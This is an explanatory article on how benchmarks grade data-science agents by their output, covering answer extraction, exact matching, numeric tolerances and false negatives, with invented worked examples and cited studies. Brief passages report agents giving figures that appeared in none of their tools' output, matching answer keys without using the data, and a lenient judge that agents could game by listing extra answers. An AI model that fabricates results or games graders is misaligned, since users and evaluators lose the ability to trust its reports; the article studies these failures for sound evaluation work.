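# Grading data-science agents by their results: how exact output matching rejects correct analyses

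## How an agent's analysis is graded by its result

A data-science agent is a language model that writes and runs code to answer a question about data or to build a data product such as a predictive model. The user makes a request in ordinary language. The agent then opens the files, writes a program and reads its output, usually continuing for several steps until it has something to report. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Under most of these rules, a grader (a program, another model or a person) checks what the agent's code produced against an answer that the benchmark's makers stored beforehand, called the reference answer, ground truth or gold answer. Judging code by what it produces when it runs, rather than by its text, is called execution-based grading.

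Grading an analysis by its result works well when the question has exactly one answer and the agent states it in a form the grader accepts. In data analysis, one or both conditions often fail, and the grader can then reject work that a competent analyst would approve.

### What the agent does, and why it is hard to mark

*Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's work as a cycle. The agent receives a query and gathers context from a running session, such as the variables in memory, the code so far and the available files. A language model uses the query and context to write code. The session runs the code and returns a result or an error message, and some agents then try to fix any error. The next query starts from the updated session.

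An agent's scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools, runs code and returns results. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework that runs several benchmarks through a single interface, includes a typical one. The model puts its reasoning, code and final answer in separate tags. The code runs in an isolated container, and its printed output goes back to the model in another tag. Once the agent submits an answer, a separate clean process extracts and scores it, so that nothing the agent did in its workspace can interfere with the scoring.

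An agent of this kind produces code, execution logs, intermediate statistics, diagnostics, and comments. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026), a case study of how well automatic graders mark one such system, notes that "the richer the output, the harder it is to grade". The grader has to find the number the agent intends as its answer among all this material.

The other difficulty is that two competent analysts can make different choices about how to handle missing values, which rows belong in the sample and which statistic suits the question. In *Measuring Data Science Automation*, Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) sort data science into sixteen activities, from working out what a business needs to releasing data for others to use. They found that evaluations concentrate on a few goal-oriented activities, such as preparing data, drawing a plot in a specified format or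 predicting a given target. These are also the activities whose end product a script can most easily check.

### One task, from question to score

In this invented example, a small online shop keeps a file of orders, and its owner asks, "What was our average delivery time in March, in days?" The file contains the first three columns below, and an analyst would compute the last column from them.

| Order | Placed | Delivered | Days taken |
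|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 2 March | 5 March | 3 |
| 1002 | 4 March | 10 March | 6 |
| 1003 | 9 March | 11 March | 2 |
| 1004 | 15 March | 22 March | 7 |
| 1005 | 20 March | 24 March | 4 |
| 1006 | 28 March | 1 April | 4 |
| 1007 | 30 March | (blank) | |
| 1008 | 3 April | 6 April | 3 |

The person who wrote the task has stored 4.33 as the reference answer. Grading then runs like this:

1. The agent receives the question and the file.
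2. It writes code that keeps the orders placed in March, drops the one without a delivery date, subtracts the dates and takes the mean. The code runs and prints 4.333333333333333, which is 26 days divided by 6 orders.
3. The agent replies that the average delivery time in March was 4.33 days, and adds that it left out 1 order with no delivery date.
4. The grader locates the intended answer in this reply. This step is answer extraction, and here it yields 4.33.
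5. The grader compares 4.33 with the reference answer.
6. They match, so the verdict is a pass.
7. The benchmark score is the share of tasks passed. If there are 100 tasks, this one contributes a percentage point.

Correct work can drop out of this sequence at three places, and the agent need not do anything differently for it to happen.

A correct analysis can fail because of how the grader extracts the answer. A simple grader might take the last number in the reply, so if the agent ends by noting that it left out 1 order, the grader reads 1 as the answer and fails it. Zheng and Hsu used this last-number rule as the baseline in their tests. The agent can also put its answer where the grader doesn't look. Zhang and colleagues found that Chapyter, an add-on that writes and runs code inside notebooks, often printed its result to the console when the checker expected a returned value. On one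 of their problem sets, its pass rate rose from 34.1% to 55.3% when they ignored what they call presentation errors. Some errors in that category are real failures, such as ignoring an explicit instruction to capitalise a column name.

If the reference answer is 4.33 and the agent reports 4.3333, a grader that requires identical strings rejects the result. Exact matching accepts a result only if it is identical to the reference answer, or nearly so under a fixed rule. A common rule is a tolerance, the largest numerical difference that still passes. With a tolerance of 0.01, the grader accepts 4.3333 and rejects 4.3, though the difference would hardly matter to the shop's owner. Nie and colleagues describe their metric for analysis tasks as exact match with a slight numerical tolerance, yet Zheng and Hsu report that the default scorer in DSGym treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers.

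The problem may also be in the reference answer. If the task's author wrote code that counted the missing delivery as zero days, the stored value would be 26 divided by 7, or 3.71, and every agent that did the analysis correctly would fail. Neither better extraction nor a sensible tolerance would fix this. Or the author may have taken the question to mean parcels that arrived in March, of which there are five, with a mean of 4.4 days. Both that reading and the agent's are fair. Nie and colleagues audited existing benchmarks and found annotation errors, questions paired with the wrong answers, and vague formatting instructions in several widely used ones.

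### The two errors a grader can make

Imagine that the agent attempts 100 tasks, and that a careful analyst afterwards rereads every transcript and decides whether the work was correct. Setting her judgement against the grader's verdicts gives four groups (the counts are invented):

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is correct | 48 (true positives) | 12 (false negatives) | 60 |
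| Work is incorrect | 2 (false positives) | 38 (true negatives) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A false negative is correct work that the grader rejects, and a false positive is incorrect work that it accepts. Grader recall is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Grader precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 48 of 50, or 96%. The benchmark would report a score of 50% for an agent that got 60% of the tasks right.

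Precision doesn't measure how many correct outputs a grader rejects. A grader that accepted one of 100 correct outputs and no wrong ones would have perfect precision but only 1% recall. In Zheng and Hsu's tests, no automatic grader accepted a wrong answer, but recall ranged from about 25% to 97% depending on the set-up.

Studies do not always report precision and recall, so it helps to check what each percentage is a share of. Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) reviewed 2,800 generated programs by hand for *DS-1000*, a benchmark of a thousand coding problems adapted from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. They found that 1.8% of the programs their grader had accepted were wrong, which is a precision of 98.2%, and that 0.5% of the programs it had rejected were right. The second figure is a share of the rejected programs, not of the correct ones, so it does not give recall directly. In the invented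 table, the same quantity would be 12 out of 50, or 24%. Both error rates are very low, but achieving them took a lot of work. Five of the authors spent about 1,200 hours building the benchmark, and they wrote separate checks for each problem, some with statistical tests to allow for randomness, whereas a single matching rule for every task includes no checks designed for each problem.

### Three meanings of "correct"

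The table above relies on an analyst who knows which work is correct. Papers on grading use "correct" in at least three senses, and what she has to judge depends on which sense is meant.

The narrowest standard of correctness is equality with the reference answer. A script can check this, and it is all a benchmark score counts. A human reviewer may apply the same standard. Zheng and Hsu's reviewer read full transcripts, but to judge whether the agent's number was within 3% of the stored one. Recall measured this way reflects correct answers rejected because of extraction or comparison errors, but not those rejected because the reference was wrong.

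In a broader sense, an analysis is correct if it is defensible, meaning that a competent analyst could justify the agent's choices, even if another would choose differently, and the code carries them out without mistakes. In the shop example, 4.33 and 4.4 both come from defensible analyses, but at most one of them equals the reference.

An agent can also match the stored answer without analysing any data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) tested this by giving the same agent versions of each question's data files in which the evidence for the answer was intact, missing or reversed. On questions about single-cell biology, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models were 95% accurate by the usual score, and they answered 83% correctly with no data. When a right answer earned credit only if the agent also reacted to the missing evidence and followed the reversed evidence,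 accuracy fell to 41%. So for more than half of the answers that matched the key, there was no good evidence that the agent had drawn them from the data.

Exact matching also ignores how useful an analysis is to the person who asked for it. The shop owner may be wondering whether to change courier. If so, a mean of 4.33 days matters less to her than the parcel that took a week and the one that may never have arrived. An agent that points these out is more useful to her than one that returns only the mean, but exact matching gives both the same mark. Even a valid analysis may not be useful, since it can answer a question nobody needed answered. Testini and colleagues criticise a related practice, in which several benchmarks score agents against human-produced output although the task has no single ground truth. This rewards an agent for replacing a human analyst step by step and can penalise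 one that reaches the same goal in another way.

The most important false negatives for judging a benchmark are valid analyses that the grader rejects. Measurements often include only rejected answers that agree with the stored number, because agreement is much easier to establish than validity.

### From comparing text to comparing output

Grading by results corrected a flaw in an older, cruder method, which compared the text of generated code with a reference solution. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, reports that researchers at the time mostly used this method. Some required an exact match, while others gave credit for partial matches using scores such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words two texts share. Comparing text can't account for all the different programs that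 do the same job. The paper also reports that programs that behaved differently from the reference often had higher BLEU scores than programs that behaved the same.

Researchers working on text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, faced this problem earlier. *Recent Advances in SQL Query Generation* (Kalajdjieski, Toshevska and Stojanovska, 2020) explains that swapping two conditions in a query's filter changes its text but not its meaning. *Seq2SQL* (2017) therefore used execution accuracy, the share of queries that return the correct result. Because a query that does not correspond to the question can return the right result by chance, the paper also reported the share of queries whose text matched the reference exactly. By 2020 the field commonly used both measures together.

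Data science adopted output-based grading later, partly because the code has to be run and the data it needs is often missing. Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents that mix code, text and results, and these tend to circulate without their data files. For *Execution-based Evaluation for Data Science Code Generation Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from a large set of public notebooks, fetched the missing data from the original repositories, ran everything, and discarded what failed. Two students then wrote a description of each remaining task, including how to print the output. The resulting benchmark, ExeDS, has 534 problems. It was an early case of scoring data-science code by its output, though not the first to run such code; the paper cites earlier work that applied unit tests to teaching notebooks.

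The grader in ExeDS compares the output of the generated code with the output of the reference code. It converts numbers to two decimal places first, so 4.3333 and 4.33 would agree, and it strips explanatory text. More than half of the reference outputs are single numbers, about a third are lists or similar structures, and the rest are tables. Five of the models that Huang and colleagues tested show how little the old scores had to do with the new one (all figures are percentages except BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100):

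| Model | BLEU | Code text identical | Output matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-neo-2.7B | 9.1 | 0.4 | 13.3 |
| CodeGPT | 26.4 | 1.5 | 12.7 |
| PyMT5 | 25.7 | 2.8 | 19.7 |
| Codex | 3.9 | 0.0 | 27.7 |
| JuPyT5 | 35.3 | 6.2 | 31.6 |

Codex had nearly the lowest BLEU score of any model in the experiment but the second-highest share of correct outputs. The researchers had trained every other model further on notebook code, which probably explains why Codex's programs looked so unlike the references yet worked so often.

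Output matching produces false negatives of its own. Huang and colleagues call a plain check for identical outputs too strict because it rejects correct results that are formatted differently. When they sorted 50 outputs marked wrong from their best model by cause, 56% came from incorrect code and 12% were partly correct. In another 8%, the code was correct but never printed the result, and in the remaining 24% it printed too much. In one case, the task was to give the dimensions of a table. The model's code displayed a full summary that included the number of rows and columns, and was marked wrong.

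Others loosened the comparison within weeks. Lai and colleagues warned that demanding exact equality can reject correct programs, because decimal arithmetic leaves tiny differences, some tasks call for random output, and many questions leave parameters open. In *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) examined a small sample of the requests that data scientists had written for their benchmark. About 45% did not contain enough information to determine the exact reference output, often because the data scientists had not said which columns the resulting table should have, so the benchmark's grader accepts approximate matches.

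### What current benchmarks compare

Benchmarks now vary a good deal in what they compare, and the simplest compare a single value. *AutoSciBench* (2026), a system that generates benchmark questions automatically, requires agents to end with a single line that starts with "FINAL ANSWER:" and grades that line by exact string match. To make this workable, it instructs the question-writing model to ensure that both the answer and the necessary intermediate choices are unique. This avoids ambiguity in grading by excluding questions on which analysts might reasonably differ. *DSBench* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the answer to an analysis question is "unique and certain", but it uses a language model to decide whether the agent's answer means the same as the reference.

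If the output is a table, the grader also needs rules about row order and column names. If the task is to build a predictive model, the agent submits a file of predictions, and there is no single correct file. Jing and colleagues score each file with the metric of the competition the task came from, and convert the result to a common scale, max((p − b)/(g − b), 0), where p is the agent's performance, b is a baseline's performance and g is the best recorded performance. An agent that does no better than the baseline gets 0, and one that equals the best gets 1. Two quite different models can get the same score, so these tasks largely avoid the problem of accepting only one answer.

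Some benchmarks check whole work products. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sets 275 tasks on a working desktop computer, each with a Python program that inspects the values, charts, trained models or reports the agent produces. Longer written reports usually need a list of criteria or a model as judge. When the data change from day to day, a stored number becomes outdated. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) therefore uses execution accuracy, a measure from text-to-SQL, with reference code that the grader runs on the live data during the test.

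Despite this variety, strict matching on a single value remains popular, and for good reasons. It costs almost nothing per answer and gives the same verdict every time. A fluent, confident explanation also can't make a wrong answer pass, because the script reads only the final number. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) supports the method with its own data. Its 70 questions ask agents to find exact figures in scanned records of the US Treasury. The grader takes the number on the last line marked "ANSWER:" and checks whether it falls within a narrow range, about a dollar either way for sums of money. Grading every stored reply again reproduced all 2,100 verdicts. A language model grading with the same answer keys passed 32 wrong answers, most of them off by one digit.

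A looser rule would defeat the purpose in that setting. The right answer to one question is $6,679,298,407.45, and more than half of the attempts gave $6,679,296,407.45 after misreading a faint 8 as a 6. A tolerance of 1% would have accepted all of them. But the task suits this kind of grading unusually well, because a printed figure in an old ledger has one true value, which the table's own totals can confirm. Even here, the script checks only the number, so it passed four replies from one agent whose figures appeared in none of its tools' output. One of the 70 questions can also be read in a second way, which the answer key marks wrong.

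## Finding the final answer in the agent's output

A grader can easily find an answer that the agent puts on its own marked line, as Tambi and colleagues required their agents to do. Many agents don't write that way. Their users want to see what the data looked like, what the code did and what might be worth checking next, which adds row counts, averages, significance levels and years to the output. A one-sentence reply to the shop owner's question contains one or two numbers, but a full transcript of the same work might contain fifty, only one of which is the answer.

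To measure how often graders miss a correct answer, Zheng and Hsu compared several ways of extracting the answer from one agent's output on the same 153 tasks.

### A conversational agent in a single-answer benchmark

The agent was LAMBDA, an open-source system with two language-model roles. The programmer writes and runs code, and the inspector suggests fixes when the code fails. *LAMBDA* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who don't code. They talk to it in ordinary language and can step in at any stage. Its final response consists of a summary and suggested next steps, which suits a conversation, so the answer is rarely the last thing in the reply.

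The tasks came from QRData, a benchmark of statistical and causal questions. Liu, Wu and colleagues assembled it from textbooks, online courses and academic papers (*Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?*, 2024). Zheng and Hsu ran LAMBDA through DSGym on the questions whose reference answer is a single number. Nie and colleagues give DSGym's own agent a tag for its final answer, but LAMBDA's output does not mark the final answer.

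The human reviewer found that LAMBDA's number was within 3% of the reference answer in 72 of the 153 runs. The other 81 runs include some defensible work, such as a one-sided p-value where the reference was two-sided, but the measure of extraction is only how many of the 72 matches each grader accepted.

### Four ways to get at the number

The simplest extractor is the last-number rule, and other graders use versions of it. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a grader from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, that marks multilingual maths problems by finding a fixed answer phrase and taking the last number after it. This rule also relies on a full stop as the decimal mark, which causes errors in French and German, where 4.33 is written 4,33.

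On LAMBDA's output, the last-number rule led the grader to accept only 19 of the 72 matches, a recall of 26%. LAMBDA often ends with a numbered list of suggestions, so the last number may be a list number. These are some of the values that the rule took from LAMBDA's prose:

| The question asked for | Reference answer | Number taken | Source of that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion with stroke | 0.20 | 2 | Step number |
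| Median air quality index | 30 | 91 | Another value in the text |
| A 95% confidence interval | 0.844 | 0.05 | Confidence level |
| A p-value | 0.865 | 4 | Step number |

In all four runs, the same rule found a matching number when it read only what the code had printed.

Zheng and Hsu therefore built a keyword-anchored parser, which looks for the part of the output that resembles the question:

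1. It splits the output into blocks and scores each one by how many of the question's content words it contains, with a bonus for phrases such as "the answer is". It keeps the block with the highest score, or the last block if none scores above 0.1.
2. It collects the numbers in that block and discards line numbers, array indices and values that only stand for true or false.
3. If one to three numbers remain, it passes them all to the strict grader. If more remain, it treats the answer as ambiguous.

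The strict grader takes the candidate closest to the reference answer and accepts it if the difference is under 2%. With this parser, it accepted 62 of the 72 matches, or 86%.

One of LAMBDA's failures was on a question that asked for the probability, to the nearest hundredth, that a loan chosen at random from a file belonged to someone who had a mortgage or owned their home. LAMBDA picked out the right loans, worked out their share and printed a sentence giving the probability as 0.61, which was the reference answer. Its closing text gave the same figure. But the code also printed the first five rows of the 55-column table.

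The parser gave its highest score to the block containing the code instead of the block containing the printed sentence, and extracted the 2 from `round(probability, 2)`, which rounds to two decimal places. The grader compared 2 with 0.61 and failed the run. Zheng and Hsu blame the many numbers in the data table, but the parser took the 2 from the code. In a second run of the same task, LAMBDA did the same calculation, the parser chose the printed output, and the run passed.

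The third extractor is a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It receives the question and LAMBDA's full output, and returns the single number LAMBDA gives as its final answer. If LAMBDA never states a final answer, the model may return a calculated result that answers the question. If it can't identify an answer, it returns "UNCLEAR". A second step then checks whether the number is within 3% of the reference answer. This method found the 0.61 in the loan transcript.

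Zheng and Hsu used the language model only on runs that the strict grader had rejected, and passed a run if either grader accepted it. The 97% recall (70 of 72) is therefore for the two graders combined. Checking every rejection helped in the loan run, where the parser had returned a number. A backup that ran only when the parser found no answer would have missed the mistake. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested this lower-compute arrangement on maths questions, with a small trained model as the backup. Fixed rules alone were right 87.3% of the time, rules with the backup 89.9%, and the trained model on every answer 93.9%.

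Other checks of language-model extractors have found few errors. When Liu and colleagues first tested models on QRData, they used ChatGPT to extract answers from written reasoning, and 98% of the 50 extractions they checked by hand were right. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) reports an accuracy of 95% to 99%, depending on the task. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, reports 98% to 99% on 100 responses, though a person reviewed only 15 of them after another model had screened them all. In the one clear error, the tested model had revised part of its answer midway, and the extractor missed the change. This is worrying for data science because an agent that reruns its analysis after spotting a mistake leaves the same kind of transcript.

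The last method is to ask the agent again. If the software around LAMBDA found no number, or more than three candidates, it sent a follow-up prompt asking for only a single numerical answer. It could do this up to twice per task. Neither condition depended on the reference answer, so the prompt gave LAMBDA no hint about whether it was right.

The software sent at least one follow-up in 98 of the 153 tasks, and in 94 of them LAMBDA then gave a number that could go to the grader. Questions about categories needed the most help (35 of 44), because LAMBDA tended to answer them with frequency tables. Repeating the original question in the follow-up made almost no difference. The recall figures above all include follow-ups, and without them they are much lower:

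| Grader | Follow-ups | Matches accepted, of 72 | Recall | Non-matches accepted, of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, last number | Yes | 19 | 26% | 0 |
| Strict, keyword-anchored | Yes | 62 | 86% | 0 |
| Strict, then language model | Yes | 70 | 97% | 0 |
| Strict, keyword-anchored | No | 17 | 24% | 0 |
| Strict, then language model | No | 25 | 35% | 0 |

### What the figures depend on

The strict grader is flawed by design because it uses the reference answer to decide which number to check. It takes the candidate c closest to the reference answer r and accepts if |c − r| / |r| is below 0.02. Suppose the shop owner's agent writes, "I first got 4.33 days, but counting the missing delivery as zero gives a final answer of 3.71." The grader picks 4.33 over 3.71 because it is closer to the reference, and passes the agent even though its final answer is wrong.

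The reviewer found no case of this in the 153 runs, and the parser's limit of three candidates makes a lucky match less likely. Still, by a standard rule of thumb, if n cases contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n. For the 70 accepted runs that is 4%, so Zheng and Hsu give 96% as the lower bound on precision.

The flaw also affects the comparison between parsers. The last-number rule submits only one number, while the keyword-anchored parser can submit three, and the grader uses the best. Some of the rise from 26% to 86% may come from these extra attempts rather than from searching a better part of the output. The language-model extractor avoids the problem because its instructions for finding the number don't include the reference answer.

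The 26% is also puzzling because a last-number rule should succeed on a reply that contains only the answer. The follow-ups asked for a bare number, and the combined graders accepted 45 more matches with them than without them. Either many replies to the follow-ups still had other numbers after the answer, or the rule was applied to a different part of the output. So 26% is a poor guide to how the rule would do on an agent that follows the instruction.

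One reviewer set all the labels and could see the automatic grades while first reading short excerpts from the transcripts. Knowing that a grader had passed a run could have made the reviewer more inclined to find a match in it, which would hide false positives. Zheng and Hsu argue that there was little room for judgement, because once the reviewer had found the answer, checking it against a 3% tolerance was simple. But they also say that the main difficulty was finding the intended answer among the other numbers, and the reviewer's expectations could have affected that search. The reviewer later read every full transcript, and the final label differed from the verdict on the excerpt in 17 of the 153 cases, so the excerpts alone did not decide the labels. A second reviewer who couldn't see the grades would have been a better safeguard.

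A smaller problem is that the reviewer allowed a difference of 3% and the strict grader only 2%. The reviewer would count an answer 2.5% away from the reference as a match, and the strict grader would reject it even if the parser had found the right number. Zheng and Hsu don't separate these cases from extraction failures among the 10 matches that the strict grader rejected.

The 35% recall without follow-ups is easy to mistake for a measure of how badly graders handle long replies. Zheng and Hsu took the 94 runs that passed only after a follow-up and applied the language-model grader to what LAMBDA had written before the follow-up. The grader found no answer in 78 of them, an answer that didn't match the reference in 8, and a matching answer in the other 8.

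They conclude that the first replies were too wordy even for a language model to find the number, but some of those replies probably didn't contain it. One question asked for the event rate of a Poisson distribution fitted to a file of counts, to the nearest tenth. LAMBDA's first reply showed the first few rows of the file and asked which column to use. The first follow-up got LAMBDA to do the analysis. It calculated the correct rate, 4.4, but added three numbered suggestions, which left the parser with nine candidates. After the second follow-up, it replied with 4.4 alone. In the p-value run, LAMBDA also only previewed the data until it received the follow-up.

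The 35% therefore combines cases where the grader missed a correct answer in the first reply with cases where the first reply didn't yet contain an answer. The 72 matches in the denominator are those LAMBDA had reached by the end, after any follow-ups, and rejecting a first reply that has no answer yet is not a grading error. We can't tell from the 78 runs how often that happened, because the language model being tested was also the one used to look for the answers. Someone would have to read those 78 first replies to find out how many contained a correct answer.

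### Whether the form of the answer should count

One might object that these aren't grading errors, since stating the result clearly is part of an analyst's job, and someone who asks for one number and gets nine has reason to complain. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) similarly attributes the answers its parser could not read to the models, not the parser. In a sample of 500 responses to maths problems, the parser failed on 1.3%. Nearly half of those responses gave several contradictory answers, and the rest were extremely long or repeated characters endlessly.

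This seems right for contradictory answers, since a human reader couldn't tell which one the model meant either. But the paper then leaves unreadable responses out of its accuracy figures, so a model that gives such responses to hard questions would look better than one that attempts them and gets some wrong.

Marking an agent down for format is fair if its instructions specified the format and the user needs it. If the shop's delivery average goes straight into a spreadsheet, a reply of "about 4.33 days" may break the next step, and an agent that can't return a bare number is unsuitable however good its analysis. Marking LAMBDA down for format is much less fair, because the QRData questions specified how to round the result, but LAMBDA wasn't asked for a bare number until the follow-up. If the test allows only one reply, a first reply that asks a question or previews the data can fairly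 count against LAMBDA.

Format failures distort scores most when the score is supposed to measure something other than formatting. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it shouldn't affect scores for knowledge or reasoning. They ran 36 open-weight models on 15 sets of questions and told each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They then compared rule-based grades with labels from a language model that had the reference answers. Those labels agreed with human reviewers 97.5% of the time.

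On maths questions, the rules understated the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3 70B by 30.4 percentage points, 29 of them because the parser couldn't find the answer. The model dropped an average of 13 places in the ranking, while the much smaller Llama-3 8B lost only 5.4 points and rose by 4 places. The ranking therefore reflected the two models' formatting as much as their maths. These were single replies to short questions, not data analyses, so the size of the effect may be different for agents.

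Graders can also be too lenient about form. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, test agents that search security logs for signs of an attack. They stopped matching strings because the agents often ignored the answer template, and they wanted to measure problem-solving rather than "secondary abilities such as strict formatting". Their language-model judge accepts a full sentence where the reference answer is a bare network address, and an email address where it is the username inside that address. Both seem reasonable, but the judge also accepts two addresses when only one is right, because security experts told the researchers that narrowing the search to two is useful.

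That last allowance changes what counts as a correct answer. An agent that offers two addresses hasn't decided between them, and agents could raise their scores by listing more. Wu and colleagues checked 163 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, but the standard they used also allowed more than one answer.

A benchmark can avoid choosing between strict and lenient grading by separately reporting the share of runs in which the agent gave its answer in the requested form and the share in which its answer was right, using the best extraction available. It should also score results after a follow-up separately, because the agent may use the extra turn to do more analysis. In Zheng and Hsu's figures, the combined graders passed 16% of LAMBDA's runs on the output before any follow-up and 46% with follow-ups. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to run LAMBDA unattended,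 and the higher one to someone who will be there to follow up.

Follow-ups must also be the same for every agent in a comparison. If they are only meant to tidy up the answer, the benchmark could switch off code execution for that turn. LAMBDA could then still have repeated its 4.4 without the list of suggestions, but it could not have calculated that number in response to the follow-up.

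## Comparing numbers: rounding, tolerance and run-to-run variation

After finding the agent's number, the grader has to check whether it is close enough to the reference answer. A grader that compares text can't do this. DSGym's default scorer, for example, treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers.

Converting both strings to numbers solves this problem but doesn't settle how to treat rounded answers. The grader in *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, ignores trailing zeros, so 25.76 matches 25.7600. But it marks 0.12 wrong when the reference is 0.125, unless the task states a tolerance. Python's rounding function turns 0.125 into 0.12 because it rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit. Rounding halves up gives 0.13, which would also fail.

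A grader can also round both numbers before comparing them, as the ExeDS grader does to two decimal places. Rounding creates arbitrary boundaries, so 4.3349 and 4.3351 don't match even though they differ by only 0.0002, because they become 4.33 and 4.34. Yet 4.3251 matches 4.3349, which is almost fifty times as far away, because both become 4.33. A tolerance avoids this problem because it depends only on the distance between the two numbers.

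### Absolute and relative tolerance

Let x be the agent's answer, r the reference answer and ε the tolerance. An absolute tolerance accepts the answer if

|x − r| ≤ ε

and a relative tolerance accepts it if

|x − r| / |r| ≤ ε.

The first sets a fixed distance, and the second sets a distance in proportion to the reference. Here is how an absolute tolerance of 0.01 and a relative tolerance of 2% treat some invented answers:

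| Quantity | Reference | Agent's answer | Absolute, 0.01 | Relative, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delivery time in days | 4.33 | 4.3 | Reject | Accept (0.7% off) |
| Year in which sales peaked | 2020 | 1990 | Reject | Accept (1.5% off) |
| p-value | 0.049 | 0.051 | Accept | Reject (4.1% off) |
| p-value | 0.004 | 0.013 | Accept | Reject (225% off) |

The relative tolerance works for the delivery time but not for the year. It would accept any year from 1980 to 2060, because the size of a year depends on where the calendar starts and is unrelated to how large an error matters. The same 2% is very strict for p-values, because a difference in the third decimal place is a large proportion of such small numbers. The absolute tolerance handles the year correctly, but it would match a p-value of 0.004 with one of 0.013.

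Neither formula accounts for how the number will be used. Many analysts treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant. A 2% tolerance accepts 0.0498 when the reference answer is 0.0502, although only the first is below that cut-off. It also rejects 0.32 when the reference answer is 0.30, although hardly anyone would draw a different conclusion from the two values.

Relative error also cannot be computed when the reference is zero, because the formula divides by the reference. Zheng and Hsu add a fixed allowance of one millionth to their 2% rule. That makes the comparison possible, but an agent that reports 0.00001 where the reference is 0 still fails. A grader also has to decide whether 0.61 and 61% are the same answer, which comes up most often in tables.

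### Choosing a tolerance for each question

Since no single rule suits every quantity, some benchmarks set a separate tolerance for each question. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on data about where genes are active in tissue, includes a task whose answer is 1,374,915 cells. The grader accepts answers within 50 cells of this, to allow for reasonable differences in method, such as applying the same filters in a different order. A 2% tolerance would accept errors of up to 27,498 cells, which could hide a missing step.

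A related benchmark for single-cell data, *scBench* (2026), also allows a minimum, a maximum, or different margins above and below the reference. Unequal margins would suit a task where removing slightly too many cells is harmless but keeping too many poor-quality ones is not. In both benchmarks, if a task asks for several numbers, all of them must pass, which makes tight tolerances riskier. If each of five correct numbers has an independent 98% chance of passing, the whole answer has only about a 90% chance.

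*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, also replaced a general rule with an accepted range for each question. The earlier version told the grader that a number had to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so the precision an agent needed depended on how many digits the question's author had happened to write down. The revised version also puts numbers that are really identifiers or codes in a separate category, because a close answer to those is meaningless.

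When a field uses one rule for comparing all numbers, the choice of rule directly affects scores. *ChartAgent* (2025), a system that answers questions about charts, uses the standard 5% relative tolerance for such questions, which makes sense for values read off an axis. Its measured accuracy rose when its developers widened the tolerance to 10% or 15%. A wider tolerance accepts every answer that a narrower one does, so widening it cannot lower accuracy. Two accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same tolerance.

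*MedPhysBench* (2026) has one of the more careful methods for choosing a tolerance. Its questions are medical physics calculations, such as finding the dose from a radioactive source. For each type of question, the researchers measured how far rounding the inputs could move the answer, and took a value large enough to cover 99% of questions. They added the effect of rounding the final answer to the requested precision, then chose the tightest of five standard tolerances that covered the total. This tolerance was 1% for most types of question and 0.5% for one that required four significant figures. They widened the tolerance for another type from 1% to 2% because people solving those questions also have to round distances along the way.

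A band chosen like this rarely rejects correct work because of rounding, but it also accepts mistakes that change the answer by less than the band. In one group of questions, on calibrating a radiotherapy beam, the grader never detected when a solution left out either of two required correction factors, because each factor changed the answer too little. No tolerance can fix this, since a rounding difference and a small mistake can produce the same number. The researchers therefore used only larger mistakes in the part of the benchmark where models have to find errors.

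### Setting the tolerance from repeated runs

Some correct analyses give a slightly different number on each run because the code shuffles the data or starts a model from random values. Whoever sets the tolerance for such a result needs to know how much it normally varies, and the simplest way to find out is to run the reference code more than once.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) did this for a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published results from the original code and data. The benchmark covers 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a model. It passes a task only if all its answers are right.

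The researchers ran each paper's code three times by hand. They then accepted an agent's number if it fell within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next run 95% of the time. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up by a team that includes four of the five original authors, give the calculation as code. In ordinary notation it is

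m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of runs, m is their mean and s is their standard deviation, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the fact that a few runs give only a rough idea of the spread. For three runs, t is 4.303.

Suppose the three runs give accuracies of 95.8, 96.1 and 96.4:

1. The mean is 96.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3.
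2. The square root of 1 + 1/3 is 1.155.
3. The margin is 4.303 × 0.3 × 1.155, or 1.49.
4. The grader accepts anything from about 94.6 to 97.6.

A confidence interval for the mean would be narrower, about 95.4 to 96.8, but it estimates the average of a very large number of runs. The agent reports a single run, which varies around that average.

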